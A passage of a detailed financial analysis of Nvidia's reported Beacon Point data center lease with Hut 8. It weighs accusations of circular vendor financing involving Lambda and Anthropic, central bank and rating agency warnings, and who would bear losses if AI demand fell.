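Nvidia's rent at Beacon Point would go to Hut 8 and its bondholders, who are paying for a building, and none of it would come back to Nvidia as chip orders. Lambda has to find the money for the chips elsewhere.

| Cost | Who pays | Nvidia's part |
|---|---|---|
| First building, about $4.5 billion | Hut 8 and its bondholders | Reportedly owes the rent that repays them |
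| Nvidia equipment, about $14 billion | Lambda, using money from shareholders and lenders | Owns some of Lambda's shares |
| Computing power, $35 billion over six years | Anthropic | Owns some of Anthropic's shares |
| Use of Claude | Anthropic's customers | None known |

Nvidia's investment in Lambda could have paid for only a small part of the equipment. The two funding rounds that Nvidia joined in 2025 raised about $2 billion from all investors, or a seventh of what it would cost to equip one building.

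The charge is weakest at the end of the chain, where Anthropic is supposed to pay for everything. Anthropic is a separate company with its own customers, and its $35 billion would be two and a half times the cost of the Nvidia equipment. But in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which planned at the same time to use up to a gigawatt of computing capacity built on Nvidia's chips. That agreement looks circular. Still, even the full $10 billion is only about 2% of the $475 billion that Anthropic has committed to future cloud purchases, so Nvidia can't be funding most of Anthropic's spending.

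It is harder to know whether Anthropic's customers will eventually cover the bill. Anthropic spends far more on computing for future models than for serving current users, so much of the Texas contract probably depends on sales it hopes to make later.

The business case for the lease is strongest if Nvidia would otherwise have sold fewer chips, but in that case critics have a point that Nvidia is financing demand for its own products. If the lease creates no extra sales, it doesn't inflate demand, but Nvidia has taken on 15 years of rent for little benefit. The lease probably creates few extra sales during the present shortage. The criticism will be more serious if supply catches up with demand around 2028, when the second building is due to open.

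### The Federal Reserve's account

The US Federal Reserve examined data center financing in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that none of the previous five editions had a section on the subject.

According to 樊 (2026), in the Chinese news summary *美联储重磅报告*, the Fed says AI chip designers often guarantee the future value of chips that a customer offers as collateral, which makes lenders more willing to fund the purchase. Chip designers and hyperscalers often buy shares in the same customers as well, and the Fed says this combination produces circular financing.

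The Fed thinks the large companies could absorb losses in a downturn and limit the damage to the rest of the financial system, as now財經's *聯儲局調查* (2026) explains. But it also sees a danger that they could lose far more than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest. Both points are about who would bear the losses, not whether the demand is real.

Beacon Point differs from the Fed's example because the reported support is rent on a building, with no known guarantee of the chips' value. It belongs with the more than $1 trillion of leases that, by the Fed's count, seven large technology companies have signed but not yet started. The Beacon Point lease, at $19.6 billion, would be less than 2% of that total. The same companies have more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Lichtenberg also cites the Fed's caution that these amounts are undiscounted and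 "not directly comparable" with debt.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in a speech on 16 November that such opacity can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Hut 8, for example, has not named its tenant at Beacon Point, and Nvidia's note on leases for third parties does not name a landlord, so investors in either company have to match the amounts and dates themselves.

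The Fed also surveyed 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms in September and October. Of them, 87% named AI as a major risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. Their worries included cyberattacks and high share prices, so the survey is weak evidence of concern about circular financing in particular. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In an August letter, he specifically listed "cross-investments" among AI companies as a risk, according to Wolf Street's *ai leverage out the wazoo sky high asset prices private credit* (2026).

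### Are Nvidia's customers spending Nvidia's money?

Ed Zitron, a technology writer, makes the broadest version of the accusation. In *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part One)* (Zitron, 2026), he says that Nvidia's biggest customers are "for the most part, funded by NVIDIA". This is hard to accept because, by his own figures, 50% to 60% of Nvidia's chip sales go to hyperscalers, which have large businesses of their own. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper found that data center builders' investment nearly matches the cash from their operations and that they are relying more on debt, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). Debt makes them more fragile, but most of the money they invest comes from their customers and lenders, not from Nvidia.

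Zitron's argument is stronger for Nvidia's sales to customers other than hyperscalers. He cites Vivek Arya, a Bank of America analyst, who said in June that Nvidia's sales to neoclouds, governments and companies running their own equipment were about equal to its sales to hyperscalers. Zitron found little evidence of large government projects, so he suspects that neoclouds with borrowed money account for most of the sales outside the hyperscalers.

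Nvidia's figures for the July quarter support the rough split. Hyperscalers accounted for $49 billion of its $89 billion in data center sales (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). The other $40 billion combines sales to neoclouds that Nvidia has supported with sales to governments and businesses that need no help. Without a separate figure for the supported neoclouds, Zitron can't establish how much of Nvidia's revenue is circular, and Nvidia can't show convincingly that the share is small.

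Purchases by customers outside the hyperscalers are also growing faster, and they supplied about $8 billion of the $13.6 billion increase in data center sales that quarter. Tunguz (2026), in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, attributes most of the increase to neoclouds, but the figures cover all non-hyperscaler customers. He thinks the shift diversifies Nvidia's business, and that these customers have weaker finances and will need more credit from Nvidia.

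Estrada reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Kress, told investors in August that hyperscalers would remain a major source of growth, but argued that Nvidia's sales were increasingly spread across other kinds of customers. But a wider customer base is safer only if the new customers can pay without Nvidia's help. Lambda is a clear example of the problem, because the equipment for one building would cost about nine times its expected revenue for 2026.

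Zitron also treats Nvidia's spending on AI developers as a way to create demand for computing. One of his examples is Poolside, which received $6 billion plus a $1 billion investment. But Nvidia hired most of Poolside's staff, so the deal looks more like buying a research team than paying for chip orders.

### Small investments and the borrowing built on them

Cape Fear Advisors, the newsletter that compared Anthropic's filings, has tracked Nvidia's investments in individual cloud companies. *NVIDIA, A Little Bit of Money In* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists a $2 billion investment in CoreWeave and a cash investment in Nebius, another neocloud. A third chip buyer, IREN, paid nothing and recorded the shares as part of the cost of its machines, so the shares in that deal seem to have been more like part of the price.

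Sums like these look small compared with Nvidia's sales. The CoreWeave investment equals about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter alone. Even if CoreWeave spent the whole investment on Nvidia chips, the effect on reported growth would be slight.

This defense is weaker for Nvidia's investments as a whole, which are too large to dismiss. Nvidia spent $42 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July, or about 24 cents for every dollar of its roughly $178 billion in revenue. Much less than 24 cents comes back to Nvidia, because some of these companies may not buy its chips, and those that do also spend money on staff and other suppliers.

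An investment also has a larger effect than its size suggests if the customer can borrow against it. If Lambda put $4 billion of shareholders' money into equipment for the Texas building and borrowed the rest, each dollar from shareholders would support $3.50 of chip orders. Nvidia's lease has an even larger effect relative to its immediate cost, since it supported $4.25 billion of bonds before any rent was due.

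Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest*, raises a different concern about the $105 billion of guaranties in Ohio. They can end when OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating, which Nvidia does not control. The newsletter adds that a single credit standing sets the price of four separate instruments. Several commitments that look independent could therefore lose value together. Nvidia's ties to Anthropic have a similar weakness, because Anthropic's success affects the value of Nvidia's shares in it, Lambda's ability to pay and the demand for more chips.

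Investors in corporate debt have made related complaints. *从卖芯片到租机房，英伟达500亿数据中心租约曝光* (张, 2026) reports that Sal Naro, chief investment officer of Coherence Credit Strategies, criticized opaque deals, off-balance-sheet arrangements and ties between companies. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, said that Nvidia's investments had increased confidence in AI construction, but that a growing share of capital was funding future customers. Both were responding to more than the Texas lease, since Nvidia was then discussing a guarantee of up to $250 billion for OpenAI.

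钟 cites analysts who fear a repeat of the 2008 mortgage crisis with computing power as the collateral. The comparison fits Beacon Point poorly. Its bonds depend on one tenant with a strong credit rating, whereas the 2008 mortgage securities depended on large numbers of households, many of which could not afford their loans.

### Why customers are taking longer to pay

Tunguz's best evidence of vendor financing is that Nvidia's customers are taking longer to pay their bills. The average time rose from 45 days to 60 in the quarter to July, after staying between 43 and 46 days for eight quarters. Revenue grew by 18% in the quarter, but the amount customers owed grew by 64%, to $63 billion.

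The extra credit is easy to estimate. Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion over 91 days, so 45 days of unpaid sales would have been:

$96.2 billion × 45 / 91 = about $48 billion

Customers therefore owed Nvidia about $15 billion more than they would have under the old pattern, an amount equal to three quarters of the base rent at Beacon Point. Nvidia had already counted those unpaid sales as revenue.

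Kress attributed the change to longer payment terms for "certain investment-grade customers" on large agreements covering several quarters. If so, Nvidia gave the extra time to companies that could easily have borrowed elsewhere, and the increase is poor evidence that weak buyers are running short of money. The longer terms are still vendor financing, and they are a little surprising during a shortage, when a seller can normally ask for faster payment. Perhaps Nvidia accepted later payment in return for larger and longer orders. Her explanation would be harder to accept if payment times kept rising without more such agreements.

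### Nvidia's case that the demand is real

Nvidia's strongest reply is that it can't make enough chips to meet its customers' forecasts. A company in that position has little need to invent demand. Anthropic's spending is more independent evidence. Anthropic paid $5.0 billion in one quarter for short-term computing power, at higher prices than it would have paid under long contracts, which suggests that computing power was scarce.

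But forecasts are less reliable evidence of demand than purchases. Customers who fear a shortage may ask for more than they need, and those with money from Nvidia can forecast larger orders than they could otherwise afford. The $5.0 billion is better evidence because Anthropic spent it, though it can't show what customers will want in 2028.

Kress also pointed to venture capital funding for AI, which exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025. About 70% of such funding is spent on computing, she said in remarks quoted by Estrada, which implies about $280 billion for computing in six months. But this money comes from investors, so it reflects their confidence in AI more than what users will pay for it. Some of it may also have come from Nvidia, which spent $42 billion on shares over a similar period. That equals about a tenth of the venture total,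 although the two figures may overlap only partly.

Estrada's figures on revenue are more persuasive. Nearly 20 young companies that use Nvidia's technology had annualized revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 in the last quarter of the previous year. She lists the coding tool Cursor, the design company Figma and the cloud company Together AI among them. Most of these companies' customers have no reason to care how Nvidia is doing. But adding the companies' revenues together would count some money twice, because a coding company may pay an AI lab for its models, and the lab may pay a cloud company for computing.

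Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives, an analyst long optimistic about Nvidia, thought the August results eased some of the concern about financing. He told Estrada that "the yields/debt issue is not going away", but that AI companies were turning their spending into revenue faster than expected. That is reasonable for the industry as a whole, but it applies less to a company like Lambda, whose future depends heavily on one contract.

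Nvidia has shown no public sign of changing its approach since Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Kress had defended the agreements with neoclouds in August, and as interim chief executive she told analysts that "it's business as usual at Nvidia" (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). She also raised the forecast for growth in the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%. Her remark was about the whole business and did not commit Nvidia to keep signing leases for customers. The only known retreat, the reported pause in revenue sharing with neoclouds, came in August under Huang.

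### The comparison with Lucent and Nortel

Lucent and Nortel are the usual cautionary examples of vendor financing. Both sold telecommunications equipment during the internet boom of the late 1990s and lent money to young telephone and internet companies that bought it. By late 2000, Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, nearly a quarter of its yearly sales of about $34 billion. Nortel's promises were a smaller share of its yearly sales, which were about $30 billion.

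Winstar, which offered wireless connections to office buildings, shows how this could go wrong. In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend Winstar up to $2 billion, mostly to buy and install equipment. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. US courts later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could meet its sales targets. They ordered Lucent to return about $188 million plus interest. Dozens of other young telephone companies failed in the same few years. Lucent's sales fell by more than two thirds within three years, mostly because it lost orders across the industry, not because of bad loans. Nortel survived the crash but filed for bankruptcy in 2009.

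Whether Nvidia's support for customers is larger than Lucent's was depends on what counts as support. The table compares each amount with a year of sales. For Nvidia, it uses revenue at the July quarter's pace, or $385 billion a year.

| Support for customers | Amount | Share of yearly sales |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent's loans and guarantees, 2000 | About $8 billion | 24% |
| All Nvidia's leases, capacity agreements and guarantees for customers | $164.5 billion | 43% |
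| The same, without the Ohio guaranties | $59.5 billion | 15% |
| Beacon Point's base rent | $19.6 billion | 5% |
| Nvidia's extra credit from slower payment | About $15 billion | 4% |

The 43% is the least useful comparison with Lucent. Nearly two thirds of the total is for Ohio, where Nvidia would have to pay only if OpenAI defaulted. Without Ohio, the share is lower than Lucent's. Nvidia's leases and capacity agreements also spread payments over many years. However, the table excludes Nvidia's shareholdings, which were worth $99 billion in July. Some of these also helped customers buy chips.

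Nvidia is much better able to absorb losses. The St. Louis Fed paper found that chipmakers were paying for expansion from internal funds. Nvidia's largest customers are also stronger than the companies that failed after 2000. The Fed noted that hyperscalers' cash flow had reduced their need to borrow for a boom of this size, at least until this year.

Beacon Point has a large customer for the service before the network is ready, which Winstar mostly lacked. Winstar wired buildings and then looked for tenants who would pay for a connection, while Lambda reportedly has a six-year contract with Anthropic for all the capacity it plans to install. But if Anthropic left, Lambda would have no obvious way to replace $5.8 billion a year quickly, whereas Winstar needed many customers and would hardly have been affected by losing one.

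Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that investment in US data centers will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than investment in telecommunications, railroads or electrification reached at its peak. He warns that new financing structures hide obligations that fall due only under certain conditions. If demand fell on this scale, lost sales would hurt Nvidia, as they did Lucent, much more than the rent on one campus would.

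A genuine shortage in 2000 did not protect makers of networking equipment from the collapse in orders that followed. Cisco had been struggling to fill its orders and had committed to buy more parts, and in 2001 it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. If Nvidia's orders collapsed, its $390 billion of supply commitments would create a similar problem, whether or not it had financed any of the demand.

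### What the share prices show

Hut 8's shares rose about 30% after the first lease in May and 13% on 20 July, when it announced the second, according to *KI-Deal elektrisiert den Markt* (2026), a German market report. The two leases had the same value, but by July investors knew that the tenant had a right of first offer on the rest of the campus, so they had probably priced in some chance of a second deal. Hut 8 also published quarterly results on the day of the first lease, so the 30% rise may not reflect the lease alone.

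The reaction to the tenant's name is less clear. Investorideas Newswire's *Digital Energy Stock Hut 8* (2026) noted that Hut 8 was among the biggest risers on the Toronto exchange on 30 July, two days after the Financial Times report. Shares in MARA, another company with roots in bitcoin mining, also rose that day, so the whole sector may have been doing well. Hut 8's investors already knew that the tenant was rated AA- or better and might not have cared much which company it was.

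Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 5% on 27 July. The reported talks about guaranteeing up to $250 billion for OpenAI are a much better explanation than the Beacon Point lease, although some coverage of the lease mentions the two together. The lease is an unlikely cause because the shares fell on the trading day before the report of Nvidia's lease, and because the sums differ so much. Nvidia was worth nearly $5 trillion, so the fall removed almost $250 billion of value, while losing all the rent at Beacon Point would cost about $12 billion in present value.

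The market for insurance against default reacted on the same day. Investors can buy a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a company fails to repay its debt. The price of five-year swaps on Nvidia rose by about 14 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 82, 张 reports. At that price, insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt costs $82,000 a year. If bondholders recovered 40% of their money after a default, the price would imply a yearly chance of default of roughly:

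0.82% / (1 − 0.40) = about 1.4%

That probably overstates the danger, because sellers of such insurance also want to be paid for taking the risk. The rise was the largest within a day since the contract began trading actively, but active trading began only in November 2025. The rise suggests that investors had become more worried about Nvidia's promises to its customers, but they can't tell from it whether those customers would have bought the chips anyway.

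## Who bears the loss if demand falls

The first building at Beacon Point reportedly depends on Anthropic's payments. If those payments stopped, Lambda would probably fail first. Nvidia, if it is the tenant, would then have to pay the rent out of its other income, and Hut 8's bondholders would still be paid.

### How a failure would spread

Anthropic is due to pay Lambda about $5.8 billion a year for six years. It might stop early because it runs short of money or has a right to leave, or it might stay for all six years and not renew. Reports of the contract do not mention a right to leave once service has begun. Before then, Anthropic is released from the $34.9 billion obligation in its amended prospectus if Lambda fails to obtain its lease, which would leave Nvidia with a building that has no customer from the first day.

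Losing Anthropic would leave Lambda with debts it could not pay. If Lambda borrowed $10 billion of the $14 billion it needs for Nvidia equipment, at 9% over six years, its repayments would be about $2.2 billion a year. It expected just over $1.5 billion of revenue from all its customers in 2026. Its lenders would probably have a claim on the chips and could seize them.

Chips earn nothing in storage, so the lenders would want to keep them running in the same building. Rent and electricity come to about $0.8 billion a year at first, or a seventh of what Anthropic is due to pay. If the price of computing halved, the chips could still bring in $2.9 billion a year. That would not cover the debt on top of rent, electricity, staff and repairs, so the lenders would lose money, but they would lose less by paying Nvidia rent than by unplugging the chips. The rent Nvidia collects is therefore more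 likely to continue than Lambda is to survive, at least while the chips are fairly new.

If nobody paid Nvidia, it would still owe Hut 8 the full rent and running costs while it looked for another cloud company. The sublease between Nvidia and Lambda, which they may not have signed yet, would determine how quickly Nvidia could take the space back and whether Lambda must leave a deposit.

If demand fell, Hut 8 and its bondholders would still receive the full rent unless Nvidia stopped paying or Hut 8 failed to deliver the building. If the rent fell short, Hut 8 would take the first losses because its bondholders are paid before it is.

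| Agreement | Terms announced or reported | Terms not announced or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Lambda | $35 billion over six years for about 350 megawatts; no duty to pay if Lambda fails to obtain its lease | Other rights to leave, penalties and renewal |
| Lambda and its lenders for the Texas chips | None | Amount, interest rate, collateral and any guarantee |
| Lambda and Nvidia | None | Rent, length, deposit, and whether Nvidia subleases or assigns the space |
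| Nvidia (reported tenant) and Hut 8 | 15 years, total rent, take-or-pay, no termination for convenience | Rights to leave over late delivery, and conditions for assigning the lease |
| Hut 8's subsidiary and its bondholders | Amount, interest rate, payment dates and claim on assets | Size of each repayment |

### Nine years of rent without a customer

Anthropic's contract covers less than half of the lease. If the contract and the rent start together in late 2027, the contract will end in late 2033, and the rent due by then will be:

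$527 million × (1.03^6 − 1) / 0.03 = about $3.4 billion

The other $6.4 billion of the building's $9.8 billion base rent falls due over the following nine years. Nobody is known to have agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any of it. Nvidia could also lose money at the beginning, because each month that rent is due before Lambda's payments start would cost it about $44 million.

Nvidia's loss depends on when the building empties and how much the next user pays. The table compares the loss with Nvidia's profit of $65.3 billion in the October quarter. The present values are discounted at 6.129%, the rate on Hut 8's bonds.

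| What happens to the first building | Rent Nvidia does not recover | Present value when the lease starts | Share of one quarter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-let at full rent after year 6 | None | None | None |
| Re-let at half rent after year 6 | $3.2 billion | $1.7 billion | 5% |
| Empty after year 6 | $6.4 billion | $3.3 billion | 10% |
| Empty after year 2 | $8.7 billion | $5.1 billion | 13% |
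| Never occupied | $9.8 billion | $6.1 billion | 15% |

These figures exclude running costs and the cost of refitting the building for newer equipment. The second building has no known user and could add to the loss. If no one ever used it and the first building stood empty after year six, Nvidia would pay $16.2 billion in rent for unused space, or about 25% of its profit in one quarter. It would pay this over about 15 years and never owe Hut 8 more than about $1.6 billion in a year.

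If Anthropic left, Nvidia's chances of finding another tenant would depend heavily on why. If Anthropic had lost customers to another AI lab, that lab would need more computing power, and Nvidia could probably re-let a building with a live grid connection at full rent. The building would be much more likely to sit empty if demand for AI computing had fallen everywhere.

The risk also rises when the first chips wear out. Until then, whoever holds the chips has a strong reason to keep paying the rent. In 2033 a new user might have to spend $14 billion or more on equipment before it could earn anything. Low rent would be unlikely to persuade a company to spend that much if it doubted there would be enough customers. Re-letting at half the rent is more likely if some demand remains but other landlords with empty buildings are competing for tenants.

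### Whether Anthropic and Lambda can pay

Anthropic could easily afford the Texas contract if it had no others. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, an AI-assisted Culled Criterion article on the October prospectus. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost four times the value of the Texas contract.

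The article also gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half year, which is a poor measure of Anthropic's ability to pay. About $72.4 billion of the loss came from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar instruments as Anthropic became more valuable. In the June quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of roughly $974 million.

Anthropic's commitments to all its suppliers are a bigger worry. The Culled Criterion counts $637 billion of agreements with seven suppliers, of which about $431 billion is minimum spending or rent. The rest is maximum amounts and payments due only on delivery. Kahn, who seems to count the agreements differently, gives a total of at least $475 billion. Anthropic's cash would cover less than a third of the $431 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that minimum would come to $43 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 was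 running at $32.6 billion a year.

Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing, although not nearly as fast as it has been. No customer provides more than 10% of its revenue, so losing one would not by itself put it in trouble. But about 80% of its revenue in the first half came from usage-based charges, which customers can reduce within weeks, while Anthropic is committed to minimum payments for years.

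Lambda is the weakest company in the chain. Its two known chip loans total less than a fifth of what it might have to borrow for Texas. Its present debts are manageable, and most of the risk would come from the new loan.

CoreWeave, a larger neocloud, gives some idea of how expensive such borrowing could become. Its unsecured notes due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of around 18%, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). If Lambda borrowed the full $14.1 billion at 18% instead of 9%, its interest over six years would rise from $4.8 billion to about $10 billion. The extra interest would use up nearly half of the roughly $11 billion left for staff, repairs, other costs and profit. Lambda should pay less than 18%, because its lenders could have a claim on the chips and on Anthropic's payments.

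Nscale, another cloud company with a large Anthropic contract, has had trouble raising money. It disclosed in September that it had no binding financing for the infrastructure it needed. In October, Nvidia was considering credit support for Nscale that could reach billions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Considers Billions in Credit Backing for Nscale’s Anthropic Center* (2026). If Nvidia did the same for Lambda, it would be responsible for some of the chip debt as well as the rent.

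### What the chips are worth to a lender

A hostile World Socialist Web Site article, *Nvidia and Wall Street propose “exotic” money line to continue AI boom* (2026), described Nvidia's August partnership with large finance firms as a $500 billion plan to finance AI companies' purchases of Nvidia's chips, with the chips as collateral.

The partnership had the support of the biggest names in finance, but some investors were already questioning how lenders valued data center loans, according to ChinaTechNews' *Investors question data center loan valuations after latest Nvidia financing move* (2026).

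Lambda's possible $10 billion loan shows why the valuations matter. After three years of equal payments, Lambda would still owe about $5.6 billion. If it defaulted then, the chips would have to be worth 40% of their original $14 billion price for the lenders to recover it all. The lenders could also earn income by running the chips. By then, in late 2030, Nvidia should have been selling at least one newer generation for two years. Dina describes Lambda's chips as hardware "whose resale value nobody can confidently forecast".

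If the chips were worth only 20% of their original price, the lenders would be about $2.8 billion short. Nvidia would bear that loss only if it had guaranteed the chips' value, and nobody has reported a guarantee like that for Texas. With such a guarantee, Nvidia could lose almost as much from a default by Lambda as from re-letting the building at half rent.

Hut 8's bonds are much less exposed to chip prices because bondholders have a claim on the building and the lease, not on Lambda's equipment. A fall in chip values would hurt them only if it weakened Nvidia so badly that Nvidia stopped paying rent.

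Nvidia kept looking for more lenders after August. It was talking to insurers about loans backed by its chips, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). If insurers make such loans, more of the loss from a fall in chip prices would be borne outside the technology industry.

### Why Nvidia's losses would come together

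The rent on an empty building is a small sum for Nvidia, but Nvidia would probably have to pay it at a bad time. A general fall in demand would reduce its chip sales, the value of its shares in AI companies and its subtenants' ability to pay, all at once. Nvidia's subtenants, investments and largest customers all depend on AI, whereas a landlord with tenants in many industries can usually rely on some to do well while others struggle.

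Suppose that Nvidia's sales ran a fifth below the October quarter's pace for a year, its investments lost 30% of their July value, and both buildings at Beacon Point stood empty. At a gross margin of 75%, the effect would be roughly:

| Source of loss | Loss in one year |
|---|---|
| Gross profit on lost sales | $69 billion |
| Fall in the value of investments | $30 billion |
| Rent on both buildings, at the first-year rate | $1.05 billion |

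The rent is about 1% of the total. The table excludes any supplies that Nvidia could not use. It also excludes the Ohio guaranties, which could cost much more than Beacon Point if OpenAI also defaulted.

If Anthropic failed while the rest of the AI industry did well, Nvidia could still lose money on its shares in Anthropic, Lambda and Nscale, and on any support it had given to Nscale's borrowing. The Texas lease might be the easiest of these commitments to recover from, because Nvidia could offer the building to one of Anthropic's competitors.

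Nvidia would have some protection because it gets paid for the chips long before the rent is due. Once Lambda had paid $14 billion for the equipment, Nvidia would not have to return the money after a later default. The gross profit on that sale, about $10 billion, would exceed the $6.4 billion of rent due after Anthropic's contract ends. But that profit offsets the rent only if Nvidia would not have sold the same chips to someone else. The protection is also weaker if Nvidia lets Lambda pay for the chips over several years.

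### What the rating agencies did in November

Standard & Poor's (S&P) placed Nvidia's AA rating on CreditWatch negative on 25 November 2026, a warning that it could lower the rating within 90 days. S&P expected any cut to be one step at most, as long as no investigation or new revelation damaged Nvidia's reputation or business prospects, according to the Austrian news report *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (trend, 2026).

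S&P's stated reason for the downgrade watch was Nvidia's management. Huang had resigned on 12 November. The board refused to reinstate him, then voted unanimously within a week to rehire him as chief executive. Faisal (2026), in *S&P Puts Nvidia's Credit Rating on Downgrade Watch*, reports that S&P questioned the board's independence and its oversight of executives' conduct, and worried about how heavily Nvidia relies on Huang. 郑 (2026), in *两大信用评级机构最新发声！英伟达标普信用评级或90天内下调*, also lists possible breaches of export controls and the lack of a succession plan as concerns. After his return, Huang told staff that he would not draw one up.

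S&P's warning of a possible downgrade is poor evidence that it was worried about Nvidia's vendor financing. *Nvidia's circular AI financing* (Mark, 2026), a blog post, could easily give that impression because it mentions the possible downgrade after a list of Nvidia's commitments to its customers and leaves out S&P's concerns about management. According to Asianet Newsable, S&P had raised Nvidia from AA- to AA in June, when it forecast that free operating cash flow would grow from $97 billion in fiscal 2026 to $276 billion in fiscal 2028. The one relevant risk it listed at the time was that AI spending relies on capital markets.

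Moody's also kept Nvidia's rating at Aa1, one step below the top, but on 18 November it changed the outlook from positive to stable. Raj Joshi, a senior vice president at Moody's, said Huang's departure could affect a growth strategy that depends on Nvidia's many relationships in the AI industry, according to Cailian Press's *什么信号？穆迪下调英伟达评级展望* (2026). This concern applies more directly to Beacon Point, because renting space for a customer is one such relationship. Moody's confirmed the rating and the stable outlook on 25 November. It thought Huang's return had restored continuity but not solved the governance problems, 郑 reports.

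A one-step cut to Nvidia's S&P rating would barely affect Hut 8's bondholders. It would return Nvidia to AA-, its rating in May, when Hut 8 described its tenant as AA- or better. Moody's rates Nvidia seven steps above the Beacon Point bonds, so Nvidia's credit could weaken considerably before it became the main limit on the bonds' credit.

Traders in default insurance were more concerned about Nvidia's borrowing. Five-year credit default swaps on Nvidia cost 121 basis points on 18 November, up from 82 in late July. The November price was about 20 points lower than a week earlier, and traders thought Huang's departure might limit how much Nvidia borrowed, Cailian Press reported. If they were right, his return may have revived some of their concern. By the same rough method as before, 121 points implies a yearly chance of default of about 2%, and the true chance is probably lower.

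### The Bank of England's warning

On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank said the rapid growth of this financing was connecting more parts of the financial system, making trouble more likely to spread between them. It also saw a higher risk of several weaknesses causing problems at once. Households and governments were already under pressure from higher interest rates.

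The Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report carried by Morningstar. These commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue. The $4 trillion covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and is not a forecast of losses. It excludes Nvidia, whose lease commitments, including any at Beacon Point, would add to the total.

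Faisal also reports that the Bank drew attention to Nvidia's support for companies across the AI supply chain, which has led to fears of a "Bank of Nvidia". *The Bank of Nvidia* (Dayen, 2026) extends the comparison by likening purchases of Nvidia's chips to deposits, which the company then lends against. The comparison is useful for describing Nvidia's credit risk, but a bank can fail within days if too many depositors demand their money back, and Nvidia's customers, who have bought chips, cannot do that. At Beacon Point, Nvidia would take its losses through monthly or yearly rent, and its shareholders would bear them.

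Some lenders are trying to reduce their exposure to AI. Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly offered other investors portfolios of AI-related loans, and some private credit funds have become more selective about data center deals, Faisal writes. If this continued, the price of Hut 8's existing bonds could fall even while Nvidia paid its full rent. An investor who held the bonds to maturity would still receive the full amount, but one who had to sell early would lose money.

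A shortage of lenders would affect the second building more, because Hut 8 has not announced a bond to pay for it. A lease with a highly rated tenant should attract lenders in most conditions. If it did not, Hut 8 would have to find the construction money elsewhere or deliver the building late. Nvidia would probably owe no rent until Hut 8 handed it over.
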